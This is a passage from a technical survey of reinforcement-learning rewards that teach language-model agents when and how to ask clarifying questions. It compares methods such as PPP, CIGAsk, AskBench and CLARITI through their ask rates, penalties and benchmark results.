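Training with the full reward raised the ask rate on vague prompts from 50% to 100% in function localisation and from 51% to 85% in the research tasks. The 100% presumably comes from a test without users who want no questions, since an agent that always asks would annoy all of them. The ask rate stayed low on precise prompts, so the lack of a penalty for redundant questions evidently did little harm, perhaps because clipping removes the bonus whenever the agent gets a perfect result.

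The average number of questions per conversation rose from 0.5 to 1.2, mostly because the agent asked more low-effort questions. Medium-effort questions became more common at first and then rarer, while high-effort ones remained negligible. Sun and colleagues conclude that the agent first learns to ask more questions and then to ask better ones. Clipping may have contributed to this pattern, because a bad question carries no penalty in a failed attempt, and the agent fails less often as training proceeds. When trained without the effort term, the agent kept asking more medium- and high-effort questions.

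The habit of asking carried over to the full SWE-Bench task, in which the agent has to fix the bug as well as find it. On 100 vague bug reports, the success rate rose from 29% to about 36% during training, and the number of questions per conversation rose from 0.10 to 1.8. On the original, precise reports, the success rate fell from 55.8% to about 53%.

### Other simulators and real users

Sun and colleagues also paired the trained model with other simulated users in function localisation:

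| Simulated user | Task score | Proactivity | Personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano (used in training) | 56.26 | 75.55 | 89.26 |
| GPT-5 | 58.06 | 89.45 | 83.25 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 56.66 | 85.55 | 83.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.65 | 86.90 | 95.88 |
| GPT-4o | 54.66 | 74.85 | 92.12 |

They regard the variation as small, which is true of the task score, but proactivity ranges from 74.85 to 89.45 across simulators with the same agent. That range is almost half the total gain from training. The simulator both answers the questions and classifies the effort, so GPT-5 may be better at finding answers in the precise prompt, or it may classify effort more leniently. In either case, the penalty for a question depends partly on which model simulates the user.

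In a study with real users, 33 people with programming experience worked on SWE-Bench tasks with PPP's agent, the untrained Seed model or GPT-5. PPP's agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the others, and participants found the number of questions about right in 79% of cases. They rated it 3.75 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5. It resolved 71% of the problems, while the untrained model resolved 70% and GPT-5 85%. Its advantage over the untrained model in the ratings therefore probably reflects better communication more than better programming. Some participants complained that the agent asked generic questions, or repeated itself when they could not supply a detail.

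The participants also reported more high-effort questions from PPP's agent than from the other two, although such questions had been negligible in training. Part of the reason is that it asked questions in far more sessions. But Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that simulated and real users estimate effort differently. The participants even had an advantage over ordinary users, because they could see the full problem description and the correct fix.

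No experiment has compared the simulator's three effort classes with people's own judgements, question by question. The source of an answer is at best a rough guide to how much work it takes to give. In one example from the full SWE-Bench task, the simulated user is asked for three programming steps that trigger an error, and the question counts as low-effort because the original report contains them. A real user could type the steps in a minute if they remembered them, but would otherwise have to reproduce the bug. Vijayvargiya and colleagues raise the same concern about their own test, noting that real users may know more or less than the full report contains.

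A later study by some of the same researchers, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), gives further reason for caution. It had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative. GPT-4o, for instance, wrote three words or fewer in 1% of its turns, compared with 29% for people. In one case, it needed three turns to return an air purifier, while a person who gave out information bit by bit needed eight. GPT-5.1, the judge the researchers examined most closely, also rated the quality of the interaction more favourably than people did. An agent trained on such simulators learns that one good question brings a complete answer, when a real user might reply with a fragment and then have to answer a second question. The survey asked people whether answering took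 low, medium or high effort, but only about the conversation as a whole. Zhou and colleagues leave to future work whether the gaps are similar outside customer service.

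## CIGAsk: charging only for questions that were not needed

CIGAsk, a method that Li and colleagues tested on PACIFIC's questions about financial tables, directly penalizes needless questions. Each training item is labeled ambiguous or clear, and the reward is lower if the model asks about a clear item or fails to ask about an ambiguous one. PPP's effort term, by contrast, does not penalize an agent for requesting a detail that its prompt already contains.

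In one CIGAsk example, a user wants the "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table with figures for both 2018 and 2019. A prompted but untrained model asks for more context, the user repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong total of 131,028. The trained model asks which period the user means, learns that it is 2019, and correctly answers 73,260. The reward has separate terms for asking at the right time, which both models did, and for asking a useful question, which only the trained model did.

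### The three terms

The first term is the answer's F1, from 0 to 1. The second, information gain, measures how much the user's reply helps. A frozen copy of the model from the start of training estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once without it:

information gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)

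If a reply raises this probability from 10% to 40%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. Li and colleagues limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiply it by 0.3, so each question earns between −0.15 and 0.60.

Scoring questions with a frozen copy of the model keeps the standard constant. When Li and colleagues had the current model score its own questions instead, it asked questions on only 23.3% of ambiguous items, versus 87.3% with the frozen copy, and F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

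The third term is a bonus or penalty of size ρ (rho), which they set at 0.30:

| Item | Model asks at least once | Model does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +ρ | −ρ |
| Clear | −ρ | 0 |

On a clear item, asking therefore lowers the reward by 0.30, the equivalent of 30 points of F1. On an ambiguous item, asking adds 0.60 compared with not asking, so it raises the total reward as long as it lowers F1 by less than 60 points.

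If a model cannot tell ambiguous items from unambiguous ones, always asking scores better on the third term than never asking only when more than a third of the items are ambiguous, whatever the value of ρ. In PACIFIC, where 16% are ambiguous, always asking would lose an average of 0.16 per item compared with never asking, before any change in F1. In the version of AmbigNQ, the set of factual questions, that Li and colleagues used, 79% are ambiguous, and always asking would gain 0.41.

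The penalty on a clear item is the same whether the model asks one question or the maximum of three. The second and third questions could even earn some information gain. Li and colleagues report how often the model asks, but not how many questions it asks in each conversation.

CIGAsk compares the sum of F1 and the bonus across attempts, as GRPO normally does, but it normalizes information gain separately, subtracting the average for all the questions in the group and dividing by their spread. The division cancels out the factor of 0.3. An average question gets no credit from this term, and a useful question gets negative credit if the others in its group were more useful. If a group contains only one question, that question gets no credit because it is its own average. This term therefore trains the model to prefer better questions, but gives it little direct encouragement to ask.

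### Removing the terms

Li and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B with supervised learning on about 1,300 conversations that included clarifying questions. The resulting model still asked no questions in 1,952 test conversations. They then ran 300 GRPO updates, with five attempts per request and GPT-4o simulating the user, and repeated the training without one or both of the additional terms.

| Reward terms | F1 | F1 after asking | Ask rate, ambiguous | Ask rate, clear |
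|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer score only | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer score and information gain | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer score and bonus | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

With the answer score alone as its reward, the model asked on only 8.7% of ambiguous items, although that score did not penalize questions. A developer who saw this rate in a system that did penalize them might conclude that the penalty was too high, even though the rate can be this low without one. However, Li and colleagues also list a penalty of 0.30 for malformed questions and do not say whether they removed it along with the other terms, so it may have discouraged some questions. Malformed questions were fairly common, and about twice as frequent without the bonus. In some, the model answered its own question before the user could reply, and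 in others it merely restated the request.

The bonus accounts for most of the increase in asking. Information gain mainly improves the questions, especially in a smaller model. When Li and colleagues trained the 3B version of Qwen2.5 without information gain, the model asked questions about as often, but its F1 after asking fell almost to zero.

Information gain may also have made over-asking worse. Adding it to the other two terms raised the ask rate by 11 points on ambiguous items and 9 points on clear ones. Since PACIFIC has about five clear items for every ambiguous one, roughly four in five of the extra conversations in which the model asked a question were about clear items. With all three terms, clear items would make up about 61% of all conversations in which the model asks.

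That share depends heavily on the starting model. With the same settings, Gemma 2 9B asked questions about 81.3% of ambiguous items and only 3.1% of clear ones, so about one in six of the conversations in which it asked a question would be about a clear item. Zephyr-7B asked about 71.2% of ambiguous items and 4.4% of clear ones. Google's steerable policy, also built on Gemma 2 9B, asked about 42.9% and 20.6%, averaged over its question charges.

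The quality of the simulated user also affects how often the model learns to ask. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the simulator with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the trained model asked on only 46.2% of ambiguous items. The smaller simulator gave a reply that matched the user's intent in only one of eight conversations checked. For example, when asked which expense the user meant, it chose research and development instead of selling and administrative costs. A model that gets such replies gains little by asking, even with a bonus for doing so.

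### Why a free question can stay rare

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model tries. If the model asks in 1% of its attempts, about 95% of groups of five attempts (0.99⁵) will contain no question. Training on those groups may still improve the answers, but it cannot compare asking with not asking.

*ThinkPrior* (2026) gives the general formula for attempts that are either right or wrong, and the same arithmetic works for asking. If the model asks with probability p and makes G attempts, the share of groups in which all attempts make the same choice is

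pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

The remaining groups contain both choices:

| Probability of asking | Groups with both choices, five attempts | Groups with both choices, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 99.2% |

If each of CIGAsk's 300 updates covers 32 requests, the run includes about 1,540 ambiguous ones. At a constant ask rate of 1%, only about 75 of them would produce a group containing a question. The ask rate can rise if those few questions turn out well, and each rise produces more groups to learn from. In the run with the answer score alone, the rate evidently rose slowly, from 0% to 8.7%.

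The penalty for failing to ask does not solve this problem. If none of the five attempts at an ambiguous request asks, each loses 0.30, and subtracting the group's average cancels the loss. The penalty has an effect only when at least one attempt in the group asks. The bonus, however, can make better use of the rare groups that contain a question. Suppose one attempt in five asks, and each answer earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The table shows the advantage of the attempt that asked, leaving out information gain.

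| Result | Without the bonus | With ρ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| All five answers wrong | 0 | +2.00 |
| Asked and right; two of the four guesses right | +0.82 | +1.40 |
| Asked and wrong; two of the four guesses right | −0.82 | +0.18 |

Early in training, the model may ask a reasonable question and then fail to use the reply. The answer score alone gives this attempt no credit in the first case and negative credit in the third. The bonus makes the credit positive in both, so the model keeps asking while it learns to use the replies. The 2016 student model trained on film questions avoided this problem by learning to answer first.

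Supervised training can also supply the first questions. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) describes a two-stage method that uses supervised training to teach a model to insert questions into its reasoning, then reinforcement learning to tune when it asks. CIGAsk had a similar first stage, but its ask rate was still zero when reinforcement learning began, so supervised training does not guarantee that the model will ask any questions for the second stage to tune. On the shopping dialogues, Khebour and Krishnaswamy's model needed only 150 training episodes to separate ambiguous requests from clear ones almost perfectly. But the prompt listed the possible objects, and a clear request had only one, so the model could tell from the length of the list whether to ask.

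*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, recommends recording from the first update how many groups have identical rewards. For clarifying questions, it would also make sense to record how many groups contain both attempts that ask and attempts that don't, because rewards can vary widely within a group even when no attempt asks a question.

### What a law about refusals implies for questions

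In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analyse how a model can stop doing something useful and then be unable to relearn it. Their model can answer a question or decline. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ, and declining earns 0. To maximise its expected score, the model should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds λ ÷ (1 + λ), which is 82% when λ is 4.5. They prove that during training it can instead drift towards declining every question.

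The reason lies in how strongly training pushes on a rare choice. Let p be the probability of choosing to answer, and let v be the model's internal score for that choice, with p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−v)). Under plain reinforcement learning, without group normalisation, the push on v is

reward push = p × (1 − p) × expected score of answering

As p approaches zero, so does the push, even on questions the model would get right. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, known as a KL penalty, and might expect it to restore the lost behaviour. But its pull contains the same factor:

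restoring pull = β × p × (1 − p) × (v₀ − v)

where v₀ is the original score and β is the strength of the penalty. The two forces therefore fade together.

The first formula carries over directly to clarifying questions. If p is now the probability of asking, the push is

p × (1 − p) × (S₁ − S₀ − c)

The last bracket is the break-even rule. It determines whether training makes questions more or less common, while the ask rate p determines how fast. If a question raises the expected task score by 0.30 at a charge of 0.05, the push toward asking is 0.0625 at an ask rate of 50%. At an ask rate of 1%, the same question produces a push of about 0.0025, which is 25 times weaker.

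Che and colleagues tested the collapse on Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 500 questions that the model could answer, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so training had suppressed answering without removing the knowledge. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from a separate group of hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. The penalties on hard questions had therefore caused the model to stop answering easy ones. Similarly, penalizing a model for asking about clear requests could make it stop asking about ambiguous ones.

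The average reward rises during such a collapse because the model makes fewer mistakes that lower its reward. With a question charge, too, a rising reward can mean that the model has stopped asking needless questions, useful ones or both. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, recovered, but only after more than 6,000 updates, while CIGAsk's training lasted 300 updates.

Group normalisation can cancel the size of λ, as it can with a question charge. When a choice appears in fewer than about one in G attempts, most groups that include it do so only once, and Che and colleagues show that every λ then acts like a penalty of 1. The cancellation is more complete than for questions, because declining always earns 0, whereas attempts that don't ask can still differ in F1.

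A common remedy is to discard groups with identical rewards and sample new ones. *What Broke & Why* suggests this, but Che and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the expected push from the reward per attempt. Resampling makes each update more informative, but at an ask rate of 1%, a trainer has to sample about 20 groups of five to get one with both choices.

The collapse happens only if always choosing the penalized action loses reward on average and the model's decisions on different requests are linked. A model that could set its ask rate for each request independently would not collapse. PACIFIC meets the first condition under CIGAsk's bonus, unless asking raises F1 by an average of 0.16 per item. Yet the model learned to ask on most ambiguous items, presumably because it could distinguish them well enough from the clear ones. Che and colleagues also did not test clarifying questions.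 Their live tests restricted the model to two options at the first word, whereas a clarifying question can take many forms and appear at any point in a conversation.

Their remedy is to take declining out of training. The model always answers and reports its confidence, and the developer decides afterwards how much confidence is enough. The equivalent for questions would be to train a model to estimate how much a question would help, and wait until the system is in use to compare that estimate with the penalty for asking. The assistant in *Value of Information* already works roughly like this, but without training.

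### Three sizes of bonus

Li and colleagues also trained the 7B model with ρ set to 0.1 and 0.5. The run without the bonus serves as a fourth point, with ρ at zero, because it kept the information gain.

| ρ | F1 | Ask rate, ambiguous | Ask rate, clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.702 | 68.1% | 17.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.703 | 78.9% | 18.8% |

Most of the increase in asking occurs at the smallest bonus, perhaps because group normalisation removes the effect of the bonus's size when the answers in a group are equally good. The ask rate on clear items shows no trend across values of ρ above zero, although the penalty for a needless question is five times larger at ρ = 0.5 than at ρ = 0.1. But ρ also sets the reward for asking on ambiguous items, so the sweep does not isolate the effect of a larger penalty.

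F1 is harder to explain. At ρ = 0.1 and 0.5 it is lower than with no bonus, although the model asks questions on four times as many ambiguous items. If ρ alone caused these changes, F1 would have to fall, rise by nine points and fall again as the bonus grew. The test set is large, so the choice of items should add an error of only about one point. Randomness in training could easily add more, and Li and colleagues trained only one model at each value.

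Khebour and Krishnaswamy's five GRPO runs used the same setting, but chance made their results differ enough that training only one model could have led to the wrong conclusion about the charge. The run that stopped asking second questions had a mean reward of 0.881 on the test set, while the other four averaged about 0.937. On the development set, the published averages imply that one run never asked at all. This is hard to reconcile with the test results, where all five asked on every ambiguous request.

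Li and colleagues chose ρ = 0.3 because it gave the best results on the same 1,952 items they used for their main comparison, so the 0.795 may be partly due to luck. They advise developers to tune ρ again on their own data.

### AskBench: a penalty for answering too early

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, use a more detailed kind of label. A language model takes a complete question, removes or blurs some of the details, and lists what is missing. From a medical question, for instance, it might remove the patient's age and history of diabetes. This list, called a rubric, tells a judge which questions are useful. The judge, a larger language model, also plays the user. The test set built this way is called AskBench, and the training reward is as follows:

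| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Gives a final answer | −2.0 |
| | Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| | Asks about some of the missing details | +0.8 |
| | Asks about all of them | +1.0 |
| Last | Answers correctly | +1.0 |
| | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| | Is still asking | −2.0 |

An untargeted question is penalized, but answering early is penalized by 1.2 more. Read literally, the formula penalizes any answer before the last turn, even a correct one from a model that already has every detail. Such a model would do better to fill the remaining turns with pointless questions. If the rewards for separate turns add up, asking about the missing details over two turns earns 1.6, while asking about all of them at once earns 1.0. The penalty on the last turn keeps the model from asking forever, but it doesn't make the conversation shorter.

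The reinforcement learning also used only incomplete requests for one model, and only requests with false claims to correct for a second. Neither set included complete requests that were best answered immediately, and the training had no equivalent of CIGAsk's penalty on clear items.

Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B and tested both models on 400 incomplete requests and on IN3, another group's set of vague and clear tasks. In the table, a redundant question is one the model asks when it already has every missing detail.

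| Measure | Untrained | Trained on missing details | Trained on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, incomplete requests | 33.2% | 61.5% | 61.7% |
| Conversations with a redundant question | 0.3% | 3.0% | 14.1% |
| Ask rate, vague tasks (IN3) | 64.7% | 94.1% | 100% |
| Ask rate, clear tasks (IN3) | 0% | 37.5% | 50.0% |

Both models became much more accurate, but both also began to ask about clear tasks, which the untrained model never did. The evidence for this over-asking is thin because there may have been only eight clear tasks. All the published rates for them are multiples of one eighth, and 37.5% would be three tasks. The rate of redundant questions comes from a larger sample. On requests with false claims, the model trained to correct such claims asked at least one redundant question in 46.3% of conversations.

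Zhao and colleagues regard over-asking as a secondary efficiency issue and suggest that developers can tune it to suit their users. But they set the rewards by hand and did not test other values, so it is unclear which rewards a developer should change. Adding complete requests to the training data might help more than raising the penalty for untargeted questions, because answering immediately would then sometimes be the right choice.

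### The price of the labels

CIGAsk needs a label for whether a clarifying question was necessary on every training item, but it doesn't need labels once the model is in use. PACIFIC's 15,087 training items already had these labels. Most records of real conversations don't, so someone would have to label each request. Li and colleagues warn that the model inherits the annotators' view of what is ambiguous, and that it may treat people unevenly if they phrase requests differently.

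Creating the ambiguity deliberately takes less work, because the program that removes a detail can record what is missing. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) produced 25,000 synthetic dialogues this way from existing conversations about tasks such as booking restaurants, and marked the turns where a question was necessary. Its reward scores the format and quality of questions but deducts nothing for asking them.

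Generated labels contain errors. Zhao and colleagues checked 50 of their incomplete requests and found that the list of missing details was complete or nearly complete in 90% of them. Some lists included details that didn't affect the answer. A model trained on a request with such a list loses reward for answering at once, even if its answer is correct.

Using a judge to decide whether a question targets a missing detail adds further uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues had three language models score the same 50 conversations. Any two models' scores matched in at least 96% of cases on whether the final answer was correct, but in only 60% to 80% on earlier turns. A different judgment on whether a question targets anything on the list can change its reward from 0.8 to −0.8, which is more than the difference between CIGAsk's reward for asking on an ambiguous item and its penalty for asking on a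 clear one.

Li and colleagues suggest doing without labels by sampling several answers to each request and treating wide disagreement in meaning as a sign of ambiguity, but they haven't tested this. A model's answers can also vary because it lacks the relevant facts, and asking the user wouldn't help with that. Even a perfect label records only whether a request is ambiguous, not how much a wrong guess would matter or how much trouble the question would cause, so CIGAsk applies the same ρ to a minor ambiguity as to one that changes the whole answer.

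## Charging for wasted turns in open-ended requests and software issues

CIGAsk labels each request as ambiguous or clear, which is enough when one question can clarify the request. But a person looking for a restaurant or reporting a bug may leave out four or five details, and the model has to decide how many to ask about. Two systems from 2026 address this by lowering the reward for questions that achieve nothing.

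### Requests with known gaps

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, selected 4,930 complete requests that people had sent to a commercial AI assistant. They had language models list the facts in each request, on average 1.4 goals and 4.6 details. They wrote two vaguer versions of every request. The "intent-vague" version hides only what the user wants done, so "summarize this article" becomes "work on this article". The "fully vague" version cuts the request to little more than its topic and keeps about 19% of the facts.

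A simulated user knows the complete request and reveals a missing fact only when the model asks about it. It answers irrelevant questions with an empty reply such as "you decide for me". If one question covers several missing facts, the user supplies all of them in one reply.

A language model then compares the final answer with the list of facts. The resulting F1 falls if the answer overlooks a fact or assumes something the user never wanted. The reward for a whole conversation is

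R = F1 − λ × number of turns

where λ is the penalty for each turn the model spends asking.

### When to stop

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the user wants a Japanese restaurant in Palo Alto. This calculation assumes that the request contains three of seven facts (the wish for a recommendation, the cuisine and the city) and leaves out the area, the price, the occasion and the need for a private room. It also assumes that the answer uses every fact the model has and makes no other assumptions. If the model has k facts, F1 is 2k ÷ (7 + k). The table uses an illustrative λ of 0.1 and assumes that each question yields one fact.

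| Questions asked | Facts the model has | F1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.727 | 0.627 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.833 | 0.633 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.923 | 0.623 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.000 | 0.600 |

The model should stop after two questions, because a third would raise F1 by only 0.090 and lower the reward by 0.1. Asking all four questions gives no more reward than asking none.

The best number of questions depends heavily on λ. The model should ask all four questions when λ is below 0.077 and none when it is above 0.127. Zhang and colleagues don't give the value they used, explain how they chose it, or report a sweep. They say only that the reward settings control how often the model asks, and that developers should calibrate them to the application.

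### Finding the wasted question

Suppose the model asks about the price, then asks "Is there anything else?" and gets an empty reply, and finally asks about the occasion. After three turns it has five facts and a reward of 0.533. Without the middle question, the reward would have been 0.633. A reward for the whole conversation spreads that 0.1 reduction over all three questions, including the two useful ones.

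Zhang and colleagues therefore score each question separately. Before training, a strong language model that can see the missing facts proposes several questions at each point in a conversation. The simulated user answers them, and the process repeats from each new point, producing a branching map of possible conversations. A question that recovers at least one fact scores

lookahead value + α × min(facts recovered, cap)

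The lookahead value is the average reward of conversations that continue from that point. The second term is a bonus for the facts the question recovers, and the cap keeps one very productive question from dominating the comparison. A question that recovers nothing scores

average lookahead value of the questions at that point − λ

This is a sensible estimate of what is lost when a question is wasted. The question gives the model no information, so the model has to use another turn to ask a new one, and the expected result of that question is average.

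The next table shows three questions the model could ask when it has learned the price and has four facts. It assumes that λ is 0.1, α is 0.05, the cap is at least two facts, and the conversation ends after either useful question.

| Question | Facts recovered | Lookahead part | Bonus | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the occasion? | 1 | 0.833 | 0.05 | 0.883 | −0.12 |
| What is the occasion, and do you need a private room? | 2 | 0.923 | 0.10 | 1.023 | +1.28 |
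| Is there anything else? | 0 | 0.878 − 0.1 = 0.778 | 0 | 0.778 | −1.16 |

Asking two questions in one turn earns a higher reward than asking them in separate turns, because the penalty applies per turn and the simulated user answers both, even though a real user has two things to think about in either case.

The scores become advantages as in GRPO, so the size of λ cancels out when all the useful questions are equally good. The model then learns to imitate the proposed questions, each weighted by e^(advantage ÷ β). A smaller β favors high-scoring questions more strongly. With β at 1, the three weights are 0.89, 3.59 and 0.31. A model that matched these proportions exactly would still ask "Is there anything else?" about 7% of the time, because the method imitates every proposed question to some degree and never trains against any of them.

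### What ends the conversation

The method does not compare asking a question with answering immediately. A branch of the map ends when the model has every fact, when it reaches a maximum depth, or when a separate language model judges that the known facts are enough for a satisfactory answer. During training, that judgment largely determines how many questions a request needs. λ favours questions that reach the end sooner, but it can't end the conversation.

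If answering were an option, the bonus for recovered facts would also offset some of the penalty. In the restaurant example, a bonus of 0.05 per fact would cut the net penalty for a one-fact question from 0.1 to 0.05. All four questions would then be worth asking, since even the last one raises F1 by 0.077.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that their model rarely over-asks because the comparison suppresses asking when every possible question at some point would recover little. But if all the questions score the same, each has an advantage of 0 and a weight of 1, so the model imitates them all equally. It seems likelier that complete requests need no questions and so supply none to imitate, and that the model keeps its strong initial habit of answering such requests.

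### Results on vague and complete requests

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B this way and tested it on 250 requests, using the complete form and both vague forms of each. They limited conversations to ten turns. They compared the trained model with the untrained model, the untrained model with a prompt that encouraged questions, and a version trained only to imitate the highest-scoring conversations on the map.

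| Measure | Request | Untrained | Prompted | Imitation only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask rate | Intent-vague | 1.6% | 38.4% | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| | Fully vague | 2.0% | 47.2% | 85.6% | 91.2% |
| | Complete | 1.6% | 42.8% | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| F1 of the answer | Intent-vague | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| | Fully vague | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| | Complete | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
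| Facts recovered per turn | Intent-vague | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| | Fully vague | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The prompted model asked questions slightly more often about complete requests than about requests with vague intent, so the prompt made it ask but didn't help it judge when to ask. Training fixed this, and most of the change came from imitation alone.

The questions explain less of the improvement in answers than Zhang and colleagues suggest. F1 rose by 0.16 on complete requests, although the model seldom asked anything. It rose by 0.15 on intent-vague requests, so better answering habits could explain the entire gain there. Recovered information clearly helped only on fully vague requests, where F1 rose by 0.29. A test on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B also suggests that questions added little on intent-vague requests. Zhang and colleagues' method asked on 76.6% of these requests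 and reached an F1 of 0.61, while CollabLLM, the model trained with a token penalty, asked on 3.2% and reached 0.59.

The study penalizes turns but doesn't report how many the model took before or after training, which is a serious gap. The recovery rates allow a rough estimate. A fully vague request hides about 4.9 facts, so recovering all of them at 0.87 per turn would take between five and six turns. An intent-vague request would take about two. The model may stop before it has recovered every fact.

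Zhang and colleagues also removed the parts of the score one at a time. Without the lookahead value, F1 fell to 0.58 on intent-vague requests and 0.60 on fully vague ones, while the number of facts per turn hardly changed. This test came closest to removing the turn penalty, but it also removed the quality of the final answer from the score. Without the bonus for recovered facts, the number of facts recovered per turn on intent-vague requests fell from 0.76 to 0.68. All these results come from a user who cooperates fully, and Zhang and colleagues expect smaller gains with people who give partial answers or change the subject.

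### Software issues: which details matter

Every missing fact counts equally towards F1 in the restaurant example, but in software one missing error message can matter more than several other details. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore measured the value of different kinds of information before training CLARITI, a module that asks questions on behalf of a coding agent.

The researchers derived six categories of information from experts' notes on 112 vague bug reports: error information, expected behaviour, implementation details, external references, steps to reproduce, and software versions. They had GPT-5 write three versions of each of 500 reports, leaving out some of these categories, and ran a coding agent on 700 of the resulting versions. The agent solved 43.8% of the issues when given the complete reports and 23.7% when given the incomplete ones.

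To divide this loss among the categories, Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained simple statistical models to predict success from the categories present in a report. They then calculated each category's Shapley value, which is the average change in the prediction when that category is added, taken over every possible order of adding the categories. Error information had the largest value, at 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098, expected behaviour at 0.057 and external references at 0.036. The confidence intervals overlap, so they treat the order as a trend only.

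They argue that the information people most often omit is not the most valuable, but their figures conflict. A table lists error information as missing from 65% of the vague reports and expected behaviour from 33%, while the text reverses the two percentages. If the table is right, error information is both the most valuable and the most often missing.

To find out which questions a user could answer, the researchers had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions for the 500 vague reports, and a judge checked whether the full report contained the answers. Answerable questions tended to be about things the user could see or copy, such as a stack trace (the list of steps that led to a crash), while unanswerable ones were about the program's inner workings, such as the order in which its components run. As the number of questions grew, the share of answerable ones fell and the agent's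 success levelled off.

### Four averages instead of a charge

CLARITI asks all its questions in one message before the coding agent starts work, so a penalty per turn would have no effect on their number. Its reward consists of four scores between 0 and 1, each with a weight of one quarter:

- **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer
- **Diversity:** the share that don't resemble other questions, in the same message or in recent ones about other reports
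- **Answerability:** the share that the full report can answer
- **Relevance:** the average importance of the categories the questions ask about, based on the Shapley values

A set of questions that scores below 0.5 on either of the first two measures gets no reward from the later ones. Without this rule, the model could get credit for answerability by asking about facts already in the report. The relevance weights appear in two versions. One ranges from 0.340 for error information to 0.065 for external references, and the other ranges from 1.0 to 0.23. Only the first is proportional to the Shapley values. Training directly on task success would have taken too much compute, since every set of questions would have required a full run of the coding agent.

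The reward has no term for the number of questions. A poor question lowers the reward only by pulling down an average, so it lowers it less in a long list. Adding one unanswerable question to a single good one halves the answerability score and lowers the reward by 0.125. Adding it to three good ones lowers the reward by 0.063, and to nine by 0.025. By contrast, CAVEN's household robot faced a penalty that rose with each request.

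Averaging also doesn't reward a second good question. A set can't have a higher average than its best member, so one excellent question would earn at least as much as five. Yet the number of questions rose from 1.5 to 3.0 during reinforcement learning. The 0.5 threshold may partly explain this. If each question has an independent 40% chance of being redundant, a single question fails the first test 40% of the time, but a pair fails only when both are redundant, which happens 16% of the time.

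### Fewer questions than GPT-5

Vijayvargiya and colleagues built CLARITI on Qwen3-8B, using 3,000 examples for supervised training and 1,000 for GRPO. They tested it on 250 vague reports, with the same coding agent throughout. The lower half of the table shows versions of CLARITI without some of its training.

| Source of questions | Issues solved | Answerability | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | – | 0 |
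| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 0.339 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 0.369 | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 0.373 | 3.0 |
| None, with the full report | 41.6% | – | 0 |
| CLARITI, supervised training only | 24.2% | 0.382 | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without answerability | 24.4% | 0.341 | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without relevance | 32.0% | 0.390 | 2.2 |

CLARITI matched GPT-5's success rate with 41% fewer questions. It was 1.2 percentage points ahead, a difference of three issues that could easily be due to chance. Each of its questions raised the success rate by an average of 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for GPT-5, so CLARITI would remain worth using under a larger penalty per question.

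Most of CLARITI's questions still went unanswered. At an answerability of 0.373, it got answers to about 1.1 of its three questions. GPT-5 got about 1.9 answers, so CLARITI achieved the same success with less information, presumably because it asked more useful questions. It devoted 26.4% of its questions to error information, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.

The result of removing the answerability score is harder to interpret. Success fell by 12.4 points, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent by cluttering its context. But measured answerability fell only from 0.373 to 0.341. GPT-5 nano had almost the same answerability, asked twice as many questions, and still raised the agent's success by 7.2 points. Something else must have changed too, or the training run happened to go badly.

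### Does a reward for information still need a charge?

CLARITI shows that a model can ask fewer questions than a stronger model without being penalized for how many it asks. Rewards for information gained test this more directly. They usually measure how much a reply raises the probability a model assigns to the right answer or goal, as in CIGAsk by Li and colleagues.

Suppose a question raises that probability from b₀ to b₁ and the next raises it to b₂. If the gains add up and the model doing the scoring stays the same, the total is

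log(b₁ ÷ b₀) + log(b₂ ÷ b₁) = log(b₂ ÷ b₀)

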